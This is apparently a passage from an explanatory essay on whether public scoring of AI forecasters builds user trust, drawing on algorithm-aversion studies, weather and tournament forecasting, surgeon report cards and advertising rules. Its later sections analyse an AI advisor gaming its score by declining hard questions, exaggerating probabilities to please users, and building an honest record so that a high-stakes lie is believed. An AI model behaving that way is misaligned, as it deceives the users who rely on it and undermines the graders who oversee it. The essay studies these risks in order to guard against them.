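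The bonus rule helps to explain why watching a superior model could lower people's confidence in it. In the first study, a forecast earned $1 if it came within 5 percentiles of the student's true rank. The model's ten forecasts earned $1.78 on average, and the participants' own would have earned $1.38. The model still missed the 5-percentile margin more than four times out of five. On a five-point scale, people who had seen no results rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 and in themselves at 2.70. Those who had seen both sets of results gave nearly equal ratings, 2.63 and 2.66.

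In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Chatbot users can always modify a forecast before using it.

Mistakes can hurt advisors in newer experiments too. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), errors made people less willing to use an advisor again and accounted for about 15% of the variation in that willingness. The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues compared an AI advisor with human ones and gave participants feedback after each of five discussions. In the last discussion, the advisor disagreed with the participants and was right half the time. The table shows how often it persuaded them.

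| Advisor | Had been right four times out of four | Had been right twice |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 90% | 55% |
| Another participant | 51% | 45% |

A mixed record reduced trust in the AI much more than trust in the human advisors, which fits the idea that people punish machines more for mistakes. But the AI with a mixed record was still at least as persuasive as the humans, so "aversion" does not describe this result. The AI also started with more trust to lose, since it won 83% of disagreements in the first discussion and the humans won 50%. The human advisors often knew little about the subject, which may explain why a perfect record didn't help them much.

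### How general is algorithm aversion?

People don't dislike algorithms in general. MIT's *How we really judge AI* contrasts the 2015 studies with well-known research from 2019, in which people preferred an AI's advice to a human's. To explain the conflict, Qin, Zhou and colleagues combined 163 studies in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* and found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and don't think the decision needs to be tailored to an individual. If they are right, a good published score should increase trust in an AI's inflation forecasts more than in its marriage advice.

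Many studies in this field vary only the label on a piece of advice, so they can't show what happens after people see a mistake. In one such study, *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), participants judging answers to economic questions didn't systematically favor the human ones. *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI* (Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues, 2025) varied the track record. In its experiments, with 905 people, the preference for humans over AI shrank when both were improving over time. A chart of successive models' scores might therefore reassure people more than the latest score alone.

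*Interaction Context is Key* (2025) combined 32 experiments on remedies for algorithm aversion and found a small but real improvement, with an overall effect of 0.23.

### Could scoring make people underrate AI?

Suppose a chatbot gets 70% of its yes-or-no forecasts right, but a user who has never checked believes it gets 90% right. The user then sees six misses in twenty forecasts, is disappointed, and lowers the estimate to 60%. The new estimate is more accurate, since it underrates the chatbot by 10 points, while the old one overrated it by 20. But it leads to a worse decision if the user's own forecasts are right 65% of the time and the user knows it. The user would have followed the chatbot before, but will now follow their own less accurate forecasts.

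Showing the chatbot's 70% beside the user's 65% may help, but the experiments only partly support this. Dietvorst's participants saw their own forecasts beside the model's and the right answers, and many still bet on their own. But they saw these one at a time and had to notice for themselves which forecasts were more accurate. Yin and Liang gave people summaries, and their participants seem to have used the comparison sensibly.

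In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues had 609 people manage a simulated bread shop. Participants decided each day how many loaves to order, with an AI's advice for 30 of the days. One group could see the AI's total profit beside their own throughout. Only 8.5% of all participants made more money than the AI.

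By the end, this group trusted the AI more than people who saw only its advice did (4.84 versus 4.09 on a seven-point scale). But they accepted its recommendation 48% of the time, compared with 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers recruited this group four months after the others, so its higher trust may partly reflect different participants.

In the same study, people facing unpredictable demand reported less trust in the AI than people facing steady demand (3.82 versus 4.82) but followed it more (48% versus 38%), so stated trust again poorly predicted whether people followed the AI.

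### Weather forecasters

Scoring can also change the advisors, and weather forecasting is the usual success story. The US National Weather Service has given the public probabilities of rain since the 1960s. In the 1970s, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler checked thousands of these forecasts from Chicago and found that it rained about as often as the meteorologists had predicted.

The forecasters made similar predictions every day and usually learned the result within a day, which is ideal for learning calibration. But they also had scientific training and good statistical guidance, and no one randomly withheld results from some of them for comparison, so we can't tell how much of their calibration came from feedback.

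Frequent feedback also doesn't keep an advisor honest if the audience wants something other than accuracy. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Nate Silver reports that when the commercial Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. Viewers are angrier about a ruined picnic than about an umbrella they didn't need. Exaggerating from 5% to 20% worsens the average Brier score for such days by only 0.0225, so a company that cares more about pleasing viewers than about its score has little reason to stop. AI companies face the same temptation if users prefer encouraging forecasts to accurate ones.

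A chatbot also doesn't learn from the public outcome of a forecast unless its developer collects that outcome and uses it in training or to adjust the probabilities. This is easiest for an AI that makes many short-range forecasts of one kind, so the comparison with weather forecasting fits that kind of AI best.

### Tournament forecasters

Forecasting tournaments provide better evidence about training. In a US government tournament from 2011 to 2015, Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and their colleagues randomly assigned some volunteers to a short course on probability and common errors of judgment. The trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than those of untrained volunteers, depending on the year.

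Both groups received scores, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of scoring alone. The volunteers had also chosen to enter a contest that would expose their mistakes. Star pundits, who mostly avoid such contests, might respond by disputing their scores or making fewer checkable predictions.

Developers of AI forecasting bots already use past results to adjust their systems' probabilities. Each adjustment reaches every copy of the bot at once, whereas training a volunteer changes only that volunteer's forecasts. But developers will improve whatever forecasting contests measure, which may not be what users need.

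Ranking forecasters also rewards exaggeration, even if the scoring rule is sound. Suppose every contestant knows that an event has a 60% chance and says so, except one who says 100%. That contestant has a 60% chance of getting the best score on the question. Exaggerating raises their expected Brier penalty from 0.24 to 0.40, but this doesn't matter to someone who benefits only from coming first. Over hundreds of questions, exaggerating usually lowers a forecaster's rank. In a short contest it may not, so a company that wants to advertise a first-place ranking has a reason to exaggerate.

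### Surgeons' report cards

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital and by surgeon, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Surgeons could improve their rates by operating better or by turning away patients who seemed likely to die.

Some surgeons did turn patients away. In a survey by Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein (1996), 63% of Pennsylvania's heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on the most severely ill patients. The economist David Dranove and colleagues (2003) compared elderly heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those elsewhere, and concluded that the report cards had led to worse results for sicker patients. However, Eric Peterson and colleagues (1998) found that deaths after bypass surgery fell faster in New York than in the country as a whole, and found no sign that elderly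 patients had to go to other states for operations.

Risk adjustment should remove the incentive to avoid sick patients, but only if it is accurate. Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 ordinary patients, of whom 2% die, and 10 very ill ones, of whom 15% die. On average, 3.3 of these patients will die. If the formula puts the risk for the very ill at only 10%, it will predict 2.8 deaths, and the surgeon will look worse than average. By refusing those ten patients, the surgeon would look average without getting any better at surgery.

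An AI advisor could likewise avoid hard questions by declining to answer them or by answering too vaguely to be scored. Unlike a surgeon's refusals, the AI's would leave a record, because the log could include every question, even those it didn't answer. A grader could then publish the refusal rate for each subject. An AI's refusal is also less harmful than a surgeon's if the AI doesn't know the answer, because a patient whom a surgeon turns away still needs the operation.

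The report cards also had very little direct effect on patients' choices. Schneider and Epstein (1998) interviewed Pennsylvanians who had had bypass surgery and found that only 12% had known about the report card before surgery. Fewer than 1% knew their surgeon's or hospital's rating and said it had mattered much to their choice. Chatbot users usually aren't in a hurry, as heart patients often are, but they may not look for a score either. A chatbot could show its score next to each forecast, which nobody could easily do for a surgeon.

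### Advertising past successes

Investment advisers can look good more easily by advertising only their profitable recommendations than by improving. A US rule from 1961 barred them from doing so unless they gave, or offered to give, a list of everything they had recommended over at least the past year, including the recommendations that lost money. Since November 2022, advisers have had to follow a broader rule, which requires advertisements to be fair and balanced in how they present specific past advice and in which performance figures and time periods they include.

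These rules address survivorship and selective recall by making advisers disclose their misses. But clients may still draw the wrong conclusion from the full record. Molly Mercer and colleagues (2010) tested the standard warning in US fund advertisements that past performance doesn't guarantee future results. The warning didn't change people's willingness to invest, but a more strongly worded one did.

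The rules cover only investment advisers. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that the underlying law didn't cover publishers of genuine newsletters that offer the same advice to every reader, so many stock-market gurus fall outside it. General laws against deceptive advertising apply to AI companies, but they don't require a company that advertises one correct forecast to publish the rest. If a chatbot had made a billion forecasts, a complete list would be useless to readers, so a similar rule for AI would have to require summary scores covering all forecasts of a given kind and give auditors access to the underlying data.

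### Building a record in order to misuse it

People are more likely to believe wrong advice from an advisor with a good record, and an advisor can build a record to exploit this. In a formal model published by the economist Joel Sobel in 1985, an advisor whose interests conflict with the listener's tells the truth while the stakes are low so that the listener will believe a lie when they are high.

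In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, where participants received feedback, an AI was right four times and then argued for a false answer. When participants were unsure of the answer themselves, it persuaded them 96% of the time. The researchers had instructed the AI to argue for the false answer.

An advisor can lie once about something important with little effect on its average score. Suppose it gives 90% to each of 99 easy events, all of which happen. The Brier penalty is 0.01 each time. On the hundredth question, which matters far more, it gives 90% to something it knows won't happen. The penalty is 0.81, but the average over all 100 forecasts rises only from 0.010 to 0.018. The miss wouldn't look suspicious either, since an honest advisor's 90% forecasts should fail one time in ten.

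Comparing the advisor with a baseline solves part of the problem, because a simple forecast would have done just as well on the 99 easy events. Graders could also give more weight to important questions, or publish separate scores for them. None of these measures would expose a skilled advisor that makes honest forecasts on hard, important questions but would make dishonest ones if it had a reason to.

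Users are also poor at working out why an advisor was wrong. After the first experiment, participants whose AI had been wrong in all four early discussions rated the likelihood that it had made honest errors at an average of 5.7 out of 7, and the likelihood that someone had instructed it to mislead them at 5.9. A Brier score can't distinguish the two either, because it penalizes a lie and an honest mistake equally.

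If one successful deception is worth G to an advisor, its reputation is worth R, and the chance that a deception destroys that reputation is d, the advisor gains by deceiving when G is greater than d × R. Logging every forecast can raise d, because investigators could look for patterns, such as an AI's errors about one company's products always favoring that company. But publishing good scores also raises G, because more people will act on what a top-rated advisor says. The risk is greatest if nearly everyone follows the same advisor. When an advisor or its owner stands to gain from the answer to a question, a user would do better to consult a second advisor with different interests than to rely on the first one's record.
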